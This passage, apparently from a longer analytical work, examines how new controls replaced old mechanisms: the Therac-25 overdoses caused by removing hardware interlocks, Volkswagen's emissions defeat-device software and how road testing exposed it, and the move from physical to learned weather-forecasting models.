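The forecast for clerical staff needs different evidence, because the PSI's job estimates left out office work, even in manufacturing firms. Riche's *Impact of new electronic technology* describes an earlier American example. When computers first arrived in offices, people often predicted that they would displace many clerical workers, but clerical employment rose from about 10 million in 1960 to more than 18 million in 1980. Office work grew faster than computers eliminated jobs, and managers began to ask for reports that had previously cost too much to prepare. These figures end before most offices had word processors,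 so they show that such forecasts had failed before, but not that Siemens was wrong about the 1980s.

### Jobs outside the factory

A survey of factories that use a technology can measure only its effects in those factories. If a factory buys a robot, the jobs of making, selling and repairing it may be in another country. If the factory cuts its prices, its customers have more to spend on other things, which supports jobs that no factory manager could identify. Bowie and Bollard discussed both effects but decided measuring them was beyond the scope of their study.

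Economists can estimate these indirect effects with models of the whole economy, but Fischer points out that they usually leave out new products, a major source of new jobs. Fischer found only a few studies of technology's current effect on a whole economy, and they tended to agree that it had not significantly changed total employment. One large review for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, suggested that technology had created more jobs than it destroyed, mainly in business, financial and communications services.

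A survey of users also misses some losses. A manufacturer that keeps its old mechanism may lose customers to one that has replaced it, and if the factory closes, a telephone survey can no longer reach it. According to Harman, employment in the Swiss watch industry had fallen by 40% in eight years by the late 1970s as electronics transformed it. A Swiss workshop that made only mechanical watches could have accurately reported using no microelectronics while losing customers to firms that used them.

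## The Therac-25: software in place of hardware safety locks

The factory surveys counted the sites that had put a chip into a product or machine, but did not check whether the new control did everything the old one had done. In the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, it did not, and three patients died after overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits, letters and government files. Its account of how the manufacturer developed the software is partly inference, because Leveson and Turner had no access to the company's internal records of that work.

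### How the machine worked

The Therac-25 was a linear accelerator, which speeds up electrons to make a beam that destroys tumours. For shallow tumours it used the electrons directly, and magnets swept the narrow beam across the treatment area. For deeper ones it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays, which passed through a cone-shaped filter called a flattener. The flattener absorbed so much of the beam that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the electron current.

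A turntable moved the right equipment for each mode into the path of the beam. A third position held only a mirror, which staff used with a lamp to line up the patient. If the full X-ray current came on while the turntable was in any position other than the one for X-rays, the patient would receive an enormous dose.

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), which made the Therac-25, had built two earlier models with a French company, CGR. Both added a small computer to an older CGR machine that already worked without one, so the computer only made the machine more convenient. The second model, the Therac-20, kept its mechanical interlocks, which block the beam when the machine is set wrongly, and had separate electrical circuits that monitored the beam's sweep.

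### Moving the locks into software

AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer from the start and began selling the machine in late 1982. The computer read the turntable's position from three small switches, and its program controlled whether the beam could come on. The same program moved the turntable and set the strength of the beam. Leveson and Turner write that AECL "decided not to duplicate all the existing hardware safety mechanisms and interlocks". A single programmer developed the software over several years, starting from the program for the first model, the Therac-6. AECL also reused some Therac-20 routines.

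AECL also removed a safeguard from the operator's routine. Operators set some values by hand in the treatment room and then typed them again at the console, where the computer compared the two sets. When operators complained that this took too long, AECL let them copy the first set by pressing the return key. The computer then had only a copy to compare with the first set, instead of the separate entry that the seemingly wasteful retyping had provided.

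In March 1983 AECL carried out a safety analysis using a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. Although safety depended almost entirely on the software, AECL considered only failures in the computer's hardware. It left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It also assumed that software does not wear out, and that computer errors come only from faulty components or random electrical disturbances. AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, and the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying either number.

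### Six overdoses

AECL installed eleven machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. Six patients are known to have received massive overdoses. A normal single treatment is about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). The doses in the table are later estimates.

| Date and place | Estimated dose (rads) | First explanation | Outcome |
|---|---:|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | Disease or normal reaction | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
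| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Faulty switch | Severe hip injury; died of cancer |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Unknown | "Cause unknown" | Minor disability and scarring |
| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Electric shock | Died from the overdose |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | Up to 25,000 | Software fault | Died from the overdose |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Software fault | Died from complications; already had terminal cancer |

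After the first accident, the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam. Three days later, AECL's engineers replied that it could not. After the second accident, AECL could not reproduce the failure but suspected one of the turntable switches. It improved the switches and told hospitals that the machine was now safer "by at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000.

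A patient in Yakima developed a striped burn, and the hospital staff went as far as X-raying her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had not suspected an overdose because AECL had just modified the machine and claimed such a large improvement. When the hospital asked AECL, the company replied that the machine could not have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases.

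The machine's display was also misleading. During the first Tyler accident, it showed that the patient had received 6 of the planned 202 units, because the beam was too intense for the instrument measuring it. The operator was used to harmless interruptions (a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 low-dose malfunctions on some days), so she pressed the key to proceed and gave the patient a second dose.

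Fritz Hager, the physicist at Tyler, found the cause after the second accident there. He and the operator repeated her keystrokes until they could produce the same error message at will. AECL's engineers could not reproduce it until Hager explained that they had to type faster. By then, ten months had passed since the first overdose. AECL then told hospitals to remove the cap from the "cursor up" key and tape over its contacts, without telling them why.

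The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the machine defective in May 1986, but hospitals continued to use it while AECL revised its repair plan. The American and Canadian regulators had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment only in February 1987, after the sixth overdose. In March, 21 months after the first accident, users, regulators and the company met and reviewed all six accidents together.

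The reporting rules caused part of the delay. American law required manufacturers to report serious injuries to the FDA, but did not require hospitals to report them to anyone until 1990. A hospital that suspected an overdose therefore relied on AECL to find out whether other hospitals had seen the same thing, and AECL twice told hospitals that it knew of no other cases.

### Two faults in the program

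The Tyler fault was a *race condition*, an error that appears only when events happen in a particular order or at a particular speed. Several parts of the program ran at once and shared memory. When the operator chose a mode, one part looked up the beam settings and began adjusting a set of magnets, which took about eight seconds. It should have checked for changes to the prescription throughout that time, but a programming mistake made it stop checking after the first short wait.

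At Tyler the operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, then moved the cursor up and changed it to "e" for electrons, all within eight seconds. A different part of the program read the new choice and positioned the turntable for electrons, but the beam settings were still those for X-rays. The screen showed the correct prescription, and the program apparently had no check that the turntable and the beam settings matched.

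A simpler fault caused the 1987 accident at Yakima. During setup, the program repeatedly added one to a counter and checked the turntable whenever the counter was not zero. The counter could hold numbers only up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button at that moment, and the beam came on with the turntable still in the mirror position. AECL fixed the fault by giving the counter a fixed value instead of adding to it.

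Nobody has established which fault caused the first three accidents. An FDA official thought the Hamilton overdose probably had the same cause as the later one at Yakima.

### Blown fuses in Chicago

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, investigated why the centre's Therac-20 kept blowing fuses and tripping circuit breakers. This happened whenever a new class of students began using the machine, sometimes three times a week, and then stopped for months. Borger found that new students edited the settings in unusual ways, and that certain sequences of edits triggered the same software error as at Tyler. On the Therac-20, separate protective circuits kept the beam from coming on, so the only result was a blown fuse.

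The comparison is unusually informative because the Therac-20 and Therac-25 shared the error but differed in their protection. It doesn't show that the older hardware was safe in every way. *Possible leakage radiation during malfunctioning of a Sagittaire accelerator* (Woudstra, Huizenga and van de Poel, 1993) describes a non-fatal accident in Rotterdam in 1988 involving the CGR model from which the Therac-20 was developed. Interlocks can also break. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2004 report, *Accidental Overexposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Białystok*, states that five patients in Poland were burned in 2001 by an accelerator with a damaged component in its interlock system and a faulty dose monitor.

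### A function that nobody had listed

AECL knew that the old interlocks were safety devices. Their listed function was to block the beam when the machine was set incorrectly, and the Therac-25's software did this too, nearly all the time. Leveson's *Medical Devices*, an appendix to the 1995 book *Safeware*, notes that the program worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. But on the Therac-20 the interlocks had also been protecting patients from mistakes in the program, and nobody had listed that function because nobody knew about the mistakes.

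A software check cannot fully replace a hardware lock if it depends on the program it is meant to guard against. Suppose, for illustration, that a program sets the beam wrongly once in 10,000 treatments, and that a separate hardware lock fails to stop one in 1,000 of those errors. An overdose then occurs once in 10 million treatments. If a software check replaces the lock and relies on the same faulty data, it may stop none of the errors, which would raise the overdose rate to one in 10,000. The two designs would look almost identical in ordinary testing.

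A protective device of this kind also tends to hide evidence that it is needed. De Florio (2016), in *Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance*, points out that reports of shutdowns on the earlier machines never reached the designers of the Therac-25, who assumed the old software had no faults because it had caused no accidents. De Florio suggests that such reports would have revealed the danger. That may be optimistic, since a blown fuse looks like an electrical problem, and Borger needed two months to find the link even after hearing about Tyler.

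Because an unlisted protective function has no price, it is also missing from the calculation of when replacement pays.

Some people saw the problem before anyone found a software fault. In September 1985 a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a device to verify the turntable's position independently of the computer, and in November the Canadian regulator asked AECL to install one. AECL did not install it at the time. The device would probably have prevented the last Yakima overdose, though perhaps not those at Tyler, where the turntable was in the position the operator had asked for.

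### Was it just bad engineering?

One could object that AECL's poor engineering killed these patients, and that competent programmers could have replaced the interlocks safely. There is plenty of evidence of poor engineering: AECL produced very little documentation, apparently did little testing of the software separately from the hardware, and gave operators error messages such as "Malfunction 54" that the manual did not explain. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) calls a race condition the root cause and stresses that nobody had formally verified the code (proved mathematically that it met its requirements), though it also mentions the missing hardware protection.

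Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023) offer some support for the objection in *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*. They built simplified mathematical models of the Therac-20 and the Therac-25 and tested how far an operator could depart from the normal routine before an X-ray beam fired without the flattener. The Therac-20 tolerated strictly more departures. But when they changed the Therac-25's software to ignore the keyboard until the turntable was in place, the two machines became equally safe by this measure, which suggests that software can replace a hardware lock, at least in a model.

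The same study shows why good engineers might have missed the problem. When the modelled operator followed the normal routine, a standard verification passed both machines as safe. The difference appeared only when the researchers modelled an operator changing the mode partway through, which they already knew was the dangerous case. Their operator switches from electrons to X-rays, the reverse of what happened at Tyler, so the model illustrates the fault rather than reconstructing it. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) reached a similar result with a related model. Verification can prove that a program meets its listed requirements, but it does not identify missing ones.

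Poor engineering and the missing locks were both necessary for the deaths at Tyler. Better code would have prevented them. Judging by Chicago, the Therac-20's protective circuits would have too, even with the bad code unchanged. Unlike a code fix, the circuits did not require anyone to find the error first. The FDA came to the same view and made AECL add hardware to the Therac-25, including a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software was doing. Ed Miller, an FDA official, wrote that the agency could not be certain it had found every software problem, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results.

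### Leveson's view in 2017

In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) returned to the case after thirty years and found that engineers were still replacing hardware interlocks with software in medical devices, aircraft, nuclear plants and weapons. Where hardware backups remained, software often controlled them. Leveson argues that software is neither safe nor unsafe by itself, because the same flaws that killed people on one machine had been harmless on another. Software with a long safe record in one product can therefore be dangerous in another.

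She also thinks that almost all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements rather than coding mistakes, so the usual remedy of checking more carefully that code meets its requirements addresses the wrong problem. The Therac-25 was unusual because its accidents did involve coding mistakes, as she and Turner had said in 1993. But the decision to rely on software alone was also a flaw in the requirements.

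Leveson is equally critical of numerical risk estimates like AECL's. She writes that in every software accident she had studied, someone had used such an estimate to persuade decision makers that the accident could not happen. This does not show how often such estimates are wrong, because an accident investigator seldom sees the ones that turned out to be right. She prefers the approach of the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which allows decisions to rest only on verifiable facts and excludes probabilities of future events. The navy lost a submarine every three years on average before the programme began in 1963, and by 2017 it had lost none of the submarines in the programme.

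Leveson praises the FDA's first response to the accidents but calls its follow-through weak. She says the agency still emphasized reporting accidents with these machines more than preventing them.

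## Engine computers and the Volkswagen emissions case

Car makers began putting computers in engines in large part because of emissions law. A patient burned by the Therac-25 could complain, but a driver doesn't notice when an engine's computer lets too much pollution through. Someone has to measure the exhaust to find out. Regulators measured it in laboratories, but from 2008 to 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that passed the laboratory test and emitted many times the legal limit on the road.

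### Carburettors, distributors and their replacement

A petrol engine needs fuel and air in the right proportions. In a carburettor, air on its way to the engine passes through a narrow throat, where it speeds up and its pressure drops. The lower pressure draws petrol in through a small hole called a jet. Faster air draws in more petrol, so the carburettor keeps the proportions roughly right without measuring anything.

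The spark has to come slightly before the piston reaches the top of its stroke, because the fuel and air take time to burn. At 1,000 revolutions a minute an engine turns 6 degrees in a thousandth of a second, and at 3,000 it turns 18, so a faster engine needs an earlier spark. The distributor sent current to each spark plug in turn. It contained spinning weights that swung outwards as the engine sped up, which made the spark come earlier. A diaphragm connected to the engine's vacuum adjusted the timing for load. The shapes of the parts fixed the result, as with a sewing machine's cams. Until the late 1960s, according to *Understanding Automotive Electronics, Sixth Edition*, car makers controlled engines entirely by mechanical, pneumatic or hydraulic means.

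In an electronic system, sensors measure conditions such as engine speed, load and temperature. A computer uses the readings to calculate how much fuel the engine needs and when to fire the spark, and it opens electrically operated valves called injectors for a few thousandths of a second. *Microcomputers Hit the Road* adds that the same computer could prevent engine knock and help mechanics diagnose faults. According to *MISAR*, a paper named after the car's ignition system, the first production car with a digital microprocessor was the 1977 Oldsmobile Toronado. Its processor controlled only the spark.

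### A law ahead of the technology

In 1970 Phil Myers, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, wrote that car buyers would not willingly pay more for a cleaner car, so government had to shape the market. Johnson reports in *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* that Myers expected the new standards to encourage a new approach to controlling emissions. That year's amendments to the Clean Air Act required car makers to cut the main pollutants by about 90% by the mid-1970s. Equitable Growth (2016) calls the act "technology-forcing" because it set standards that no existing technology could meet.

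For petrol cars, the lasting solution was the three-way catalytic converter, which removes three kinds of pollutant at once. It works well only if the engine gets 14.7 kilograms of air per kilogram of petrol, to within about 1%. A carburettor drifts further than that as the weather changes and its parts wear. An electronic system can correct its errors because an oxygen sensor in the exhaust detects whether the last mixture had too much or too little fuel. In 1975 Congress added fuel-economy standards, which made some cheaper ways of cutting pollution less attractive. Delaying the spark, for example, reduced some pollutants but wasted fuel.

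The regulators had to make forecasts too. The 1970 law allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to suspend the standards for a year if car makers could not meet them, so between 1972 and 1975 the agency assessed the technology and held hearings. It granted a first suspension in 1973. The companies' testimony was a poor guide to what they could do, because predicting success would have lost them the delay. They also knew little about one another's progress, because a 1969 agreement with the government forbade them to share research on emission controls. According to Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art*, this created an "information vacuum". Bresnahan thinks knowledge of other firms' business is usually scarce, and the agreement made it scarcer in this case.

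The hearings were about whether the industry could meet the limits by a certain date, and people could have a view on that without knowing what would replace the carburettor. In 1965 Moore had predicted automatic controls for cars, but he reasoned from the falling cost of circuits and did not mention pollution.

### From 90% of new cars to 2% in ten years

The table uses figures from EPA (2021) to show the fuel systems in new vehicles made for the American market by American and foreign companies. Throttle-body injection sprays fuel at one central point, roughly where the carburettor used to be, and port injection sprays it separately for each cylinder. Diesels make up the remainder.

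| Model year | Carburettor | Throttle-body injection | Port injection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1975 | 95.7% | 0.0% | 4.1% |
| 1980 | 89.7% | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| 1985 | 56.1% | 24.8% | 18.2% |
| 1990 | 2.1% | 27.0% | 70.8% |
| 1995 | – | 8.4% | 91.6% |

Fisher and Pry's formula, which had been a few years early with electric motors, would have badly underestimated how fast injection spread. The two kinds of injection together had 4.1% of the market in 1975 and 6.0% in 1980. From those shares the formula predicts about 9% in 1985 and 12% in 1990, but the actual shares were 43% and 98%. The formula assumes that whatever drove the substitution at the start will keep driving it at the same rate, but in the early 1980s stricter limits took effect, which Congress and the EPA had postponed from the 1970s.

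The EPA names increasingly strict emissions standards as "one important driver" of fuel injection. It also found that car makers began adopting injection closer together in time than any of the other technologies it compared, as one would expect if they all faced the same deadline. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2011), in *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation*, used patents to study the effect of American emissions rules from 1970 to 1998 and found that both car makers and their suppliers responded with more advanced controls.

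The table counts fuel systems, not computers. Some early injection systems were mechanical or used analogue circuits, which work with continuously varying voltages and run no program. In the late 1970s and 1980s, several companies used computers to control carburettors. Hagerty's *From acid rain to EVs* says carburettors "were simply never designed with this purpose in mind" and describes the results as nearly defective new cars. Factory owners had made a similar compromise when they bought electric motors to turn their old line shafts, although that arrangement worked reliably.

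### Chip prices without the law

Bosch, the German parts maker, sold both a mechanical injection system and an electronic one in the 1970s. European car makers mostly preferred the mechanical system as the cheaper and safer choice, according to Ate Up With Motor's *Electrojector and D-Jetronic*. The electronic system did better in Japan, which adopted American-style emissions standards in the mid-1970s. Electronic components cost about the same in both places, so the difference in law is a likely explanation. Bosch had also formed a joint venture with Japanese firms to make the system locally, which must have helped.

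An invented example shows why chip prices alone would have misled a forecaster. A plain carburettor costs $60. An injection system needs $100 of injectors, pumps and sensors, plus a $100 controller. Even if the controller became free, injection would still cost $40 more than the carburettor, and by Myers's account buyers would not pay extra for clean exhaust. The forecaster would conclude that injection would never replace the carburettor. Suppose the law then bans the plain carburettor, and the cheapest carburettor that passes needs another $120 of valves and controls. Injection becomes the cheaper option as soon as the controller costs less than $80. In the condition for when replacement pays, the law raised the cost of the old mechanism.

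Someone who knew the law would have known which product would change and which of its functions needed finer control. They would also have known that the market was millions of vehicles a year, enough to spread out the cost of designing a special chip. Ford and Intel began planning such a chip in 1978.

But a forecaster who relied on the law alone would have expected the carburettor to disappear around 1975, a decade before it stopped being the most common system. The deadlines moved, and car makers kept the carburettor for a while by adding catalysts and then computers. The law also did not require digital controls. *Microprocessor Engine Controller* describes a prototype that its developers compared with a 1977 analogue system on emissions, fuel economy and hardware cost. The price of chips probably mattered most in the choice between analogue and digital electronics.

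Buyers eventually got something they would pay for. EPA (2026) reports that petrol engines now use over 70% less fuel per unit of power than in 1975, though better fuel control is only one of several causes. Almost 80% of 2024 models sprayed fuel directly into the cylinder at least some of the time.

### What the laboratory could see

The three-way converter does not work in the oxygen-rich exhaust of diesel engines, so they need other equipment to remove nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that damage the lungs and help form smog. The engine's computer controls this equipment. One type, the lean NOx trap, stores the gases and breaks them down at intervals. Another injects a urea solution, which turns the gases into nitrogen and water over a catalyst.

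American regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, where a driver followed a set schedule of speeds while instruments analysed the exhaust. Two supplementary schedules covered hard driving and hot weather with the air conditioning on. Regulators also used rollers to check cars that had already covered 50,000 miles. With a fixed schedule, results are repeatable and every manufacturer faces the same test, but manufacturers also know exactly the conditions in which a car has to be clean.

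That mattered less when the controls were mechanical. A carburettor's jets and a distributor's springs behave the same way on rollers as on a road at the same speed, load and temperature, and an inspector who suspected a trick could remove the parts and check. A program can contain separate instructions for many different conditions, and an exhaust measurement shows the effects of only those in use at the time.

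Volkswagen's software made its diesel cars behave differently in emissions tests than on the road. American law prohibits such software as a "defeat device", which EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* defines as anything that bypasses or disables a required part of the emission controls.

### Three diesels on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned the study that exposed the gap. European researchers had found that diesel cars in Europe emitted four to seven times the NOx limit on the road, and the ICCT expected American models to be cleaner because they had to meet tougher standards, as its officials later said in Reuters' *VW's clean diesel strategy unraveled by outside emissions tests*. A team at West Virginia University asked for $193,662 and received about $69,387, according to Thiruvengadam (2019), one of its members.

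The team fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California: a motorway, a mountain road and the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. The state regulator, the California Air Resources Board, also tested two of the cars on rollers in its laboratory. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports the results. The NOx limit was 0.07 grams per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

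| Car | NOx on the road | NOx in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A (NOx trap) | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km, half the limit |
| B (urea) | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit |
| C (urea) | At or below the limit, but about 10 times it in the mountains | Not in the laboratory comparison |

Car B also covered nearly 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle, averaging 0.26 grams per kilometre, which was six times the limit and 16 times what it had emitted in the laboratory. A cold engine could not explain the difference, because the team started its road tests with the engine warm, when emissions should have been lower. The team had also checked all three cars for fault codes and found none.

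Thompson and colleagues did not name the manufacturers, and they warned that three cars could not support general conclusions. The university later identified cars A and B as Volkswagens in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). Thiruvengadam acknowledges that luck played a part. If the budget had covered only car C, the team would have reported a diesel that was fairly clean except on hills.

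The report came out in May 2014. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the California regulator kept investigating, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015 after the EPA and California demanded an explanation. The American case covered about 590,000 vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016, including some Audis and Porsches. The EPA says the models with smaller engines emitted up to 40 times the NOx limit, and those with larger engines up to nine times. Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, in addition to multi-billion-dollar settlements over the cars.

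### What Europe already knew

European regulators had far more warning. On-road tests had shown since 2007 that diesels emitted several times the permitted NOx, according to *Does the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) really fail*. The Swedish research institute IVL found that real-world NoX from diesel cars had hardly changed across five successive European standards, Euro 1 to Euro 5, even though the legal limits had tightened. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 road trips by 15 diesels. It notes that nearly all the organisations that supplied its European data belonged to the European Commission's working group on the problem.

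Most people blamed the excess emissions on the laboratory test, which used gentle acceleration and temperatures of 20 to 30°C. That suspicion was reasonable, and it may have delayed the search for deceit by offering an innocent explanation. *Does the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) really fail* argues that the test conditions were not the real cause of the excess.

Excess emissions extended well beyond one company. ICCT (2017) found that diesel cars and other light diesel vehicles that had passed laboratory tests emitted an average of 2.3 times the NOx limit in real use across 11 major markets. It estimated that excess diesel NOx caused 1,100 deaths in the United States in 2015, but attributed about ten times as much of the harm to lorries and other heavy vehicles as to cars.

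### Testing on the road

A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would add screening for defeat devices to its checks. Europe made a larger change by requiring new models to pass an emissions test on public roads while carrying portable instruments. The Commission's researchers had begun exploring such tests in 2006, and a working group had been preparing the rules since 2011, so the scandal did not start this reform, but it may have made the rules stricter or sped them up.

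The road test began in January 2016 for monitoring only. From September 2017, new models had to stay within 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre, or 168 milligrams. ICCT (2016) gives the next limit as 1.5 times, or 120 milligrams, by January 2020. The allowance partly covered errors in the portable instruments.

Diesel cars then became much cleaner. In *Detected or not?*, Yang, Rushton and Tate analysed 359,502 roadside measurements of passenger cars from six campaigns between 2021 and 2023. The instruments shine light through the exhaust of a passing car and measure how much of it the gases absorb. In Milan, the typical reading for diesels approved under the road test was 0.1 grams of NOx per kilogram of fuel, too little for the instrument to distinguish from zero.

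This is good evidence that the road test worked, because early Euro 6 cars faced the same 80-milligram limit without the test and, by IVL's estimate, emitted about five times that amount. But the scandal and the penalties came at the same time and also gave car makers a reason to improve. The newest cars had had less time to wear out, too.

The instruments limit what a single reading can show. For a diesel that burns 5 litres per 100 km, the legal NOx limit is about 1.9 grams per kilogram of fuel. The instrument in Milan could detect 1.05 grams, but the one in Kraków could not detect less than 3.78 grams, so a reading there could miss a car emitting almost twice the limit. Averages over thousands of cars are much more reliable. Older diesels remain on the road, and Hooftman (2020), reporting on measurements in Flanders, considered their NOx emissions a continuing concern.

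### Reading the code or testing the car

Regulators can try to prevent a repeat by examining the software or by testing cars in more varied conditions. The argument for examining the software is that tests cover only the conditions someone thought to try. Suppose a program raises emissions in half of all driving conditions, and testers choose conditions at random. Five tests would miss the problem only 3% of the time. If the program raised emissions in 1% of conditions, five tests would miss it 95% of the time, and it would take about 300 tests to reduce that to 5%. Five routes were enough to reveal the problem in Volkswagen's cars because they exceeded the limit in so much ordinary driving. Those tests might have missed a more selective program, for which the code would be the most direct evidence.

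Code can also help establish why a car pollutes. Car C emitted ten times the limit in the mountains, and an exhaust measurement cannot show whether the cause was a deliberate choice, a poor design or equipment working at its limits.

But engine software can change its behaviour for many legitimate reasons, such as protecting an overheating engine, and an inspector would have to judge each exception. The regulator would also need to confirm that the cars on sale ran the version it had read, and check again after every update. Inspectors couldn't detect a worn catalyst by reading the code, and they could also miss faults in the code itself. AECL's engineers had the Therac-25's entire program and still needed a hospital physicist's help to reproduce the Tyler error.

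The evidence so far favours testing the car over reviewing its code. A road test revealed Volkswagen's deception without access to its software, and European diesels became cleaner once they had to pass road tests. Access to the code would have been most useful in the 16 months between the West Virginia report and Volkswagen's admission, when regulators knew the cars were dirty but not why. Letting regulators demand the software after an unexplained result would take far less work than reviewing every program in advance.

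Road tests also miss some driving conditions, because the European rules specify a range of temperatures, altitudes and driving styles. *On-road emissions of passenger cars beyond the boundary conditions* therefore measured cars outside that range. Five years after the Volkswagen case, ICCT (2020) still listed "whether there are defeat devices that have not been identified" among the open questions about American vehicles. It asked for more measurements from cars in everyday use.

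## Learned weather models in place of physical simulation

In most of the cases so far, a motor, chip or program replaced moving parts, but in weather forecasting AI replaced other software. Meteorologists had been improving that software since the 1950s, and in 2021 some specialists still thought replacing it would take "fundamental breakthroughs". Four years later, Europe's main forecasting centre put a model trained on past weather into regular service.

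### Calculating the weather a few minutes ahead

*Numerical weather prediction* calculates a forecast from the laws of physics. Lewis Fry Richardson tried it by hand in 1922, and researchers first did it by computer in 1950, as Schultz, Betancourt and colleagues (2021) recount in *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?* A weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes, each with its own temperature, pressure, humidity and wind. Equations for momentum, mass and energy give how fast each value is changing. The computer uses these rates to calculate the values a few minutes later, then repeats the process from the new values.

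Suppose a physical weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes 10 km wide, the wind blows at 10 metres a second, and the next box upwind is 1°C colder. In ten minutes the air moves 6 km, or six-tenths of a box, so the temperature falls by about 0.6°C. A real model makes linked calculations like this for the whole globe.

Many clouds are smaller than a grid box, so the equations cannot represent them directly. Modellers therefore use *parameterisations*, formulas that estimate the average effect of small processes on each box. Durran, Weyn and colleagues (2022) stress in *Toward Replacing Current NWP with Deep Learning Weather Prediction* that scientists judge these formulas by how well they work in practice. This means the old models relied on empirical judgement as well as physics.

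The calculation also needs a starting point. Millions of measurements arrive every day but leave large gaps, so *data assimilation* combines them with a recent short forecast to produce an *analysis*, the best estimate of the current weather everywhere. After the model runs, statistical corrections remove known errors from its output.

A learned model replaces only the middle step. Its developers take a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers, and show it the state of the atmosphere at one moment and again a few hours later. They repeat this with decades of past weather, adjusting the numbers to reduce the error. The network then works as a single function:

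weather in six hours = f(weather now).

The model predicts the weather six hours ahead without being programmed with the equations of motion. Feeding that prediction back in gives the weather twelve hours ahead, and 60 steps give a 15-day forecast.

The past weather comes from a *reanalysis*, a consistent record of the whole atmosphere that scientists produce by running a modern physical model and data assimilation over old observations. The most widely used reanalysis, ERA5, comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which a group of European states runs jointly.

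A learned weather model takes a lot of computing to train but very little to run. According to *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks*, a physical ten-day forecast can occupy hundreds of supercomputer nodes for hours, while an early learned model runs in seven seconds.

### What specialists expected in 2021

Schultz and colleagues at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany asked whether deep learning (the use of large neural networks) could replace the whole process, from observations to finished forecast. They thought it "not inconceivable that numerical weather models may one day become obsolete", but gave no more specific timescale and wrote that "a number of fundamental breakthroughs are needed before this goal comes into reach". They wrote that whether deep learning would replace most or all of the current systems "cannot be answered at this point".

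They had specific reasons. The few attempts to replace the whole process had forecast no more than about a day ahead or used only a small part of the available data. Weather involves patterns of very different sizes, and observations are often missing or wrong. Extreme events are rare. A decade of data from any one place in Germany would give a network fewer than ten examples of very heavy rain. Forecasters also need to know how uncertain a forecast is. Researchers had partial solutions to many of these problems, but no method that dealt with all of them at once. Schultz and colleagues expected success to "hinge on the consideration of physical constraints", such as the conservation of mass.

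The physical models were also very good. In 2021, ECMWF's model could usefully predict the large-scale pressure pattern about seven days ahead, and the best models could predict a hurricane's position to within 150 km up to four days ahead.

In January of that year, ECMWF published *Machine learning at ECMWF*, a "roadmap for the next 10 years". Its dated milestones ran to 2025 and were mostly for training courses, hardware and software. ECMWF planned to have at least five machine-learning applications in daily forecasting by the second half of 2023, and to be using machine learning to speed up at least two components of the conventional model by 2025. Its vision for 2031 was that machine learning would be "fully integrated" into weather prediction.

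The roadmap had no scientific milestones because "it would not be credible to quantify breakthroughs". Its appendix listed 25 projects, including flood forecasts, satellite corrections and a search for faults in computer logs. One of the 25 used neural networks to make the weather forecast itself, and its next step was to explore different kinds of grid.

Other specialists also thought mainly of improving the existing system. *Towards implementing artificial intelligence post-processing in weather and climate*, which came out of a 2019 workshop in Oxford, discusses neural networks that correct physical forecasts or pick out the storms most likely to produce hail. Engineers had done something similar when they used electric motors to turn line shafts.

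### Coarse grids, then better forecasts

Some researchers were already trying to replace the physical model with a learned one. *WeatherBench* (2020) provided standard data and tests for this work, and suggested that learned models might outperform physical ones where the physical ones struggled. *Machine learning for weather and climate predictions*, a set of slides from 2020, asks, "Can we replace conventional weather forecast systems by deep learning?" It describes a simple test in which a network predicted one variable an hour ahead on a grid of 60 by 31 points.

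*Can deep learning replace current numerical weather prediction models?* (Durran, 2021) presented a more capable global model that predicted six variables in 12-hour steps, on a grid with points about 1.4 degrees apart (roughly 155 km at the equator). By April 2022, Durran and colleagues were using "toward replacing" in the title of a talk.

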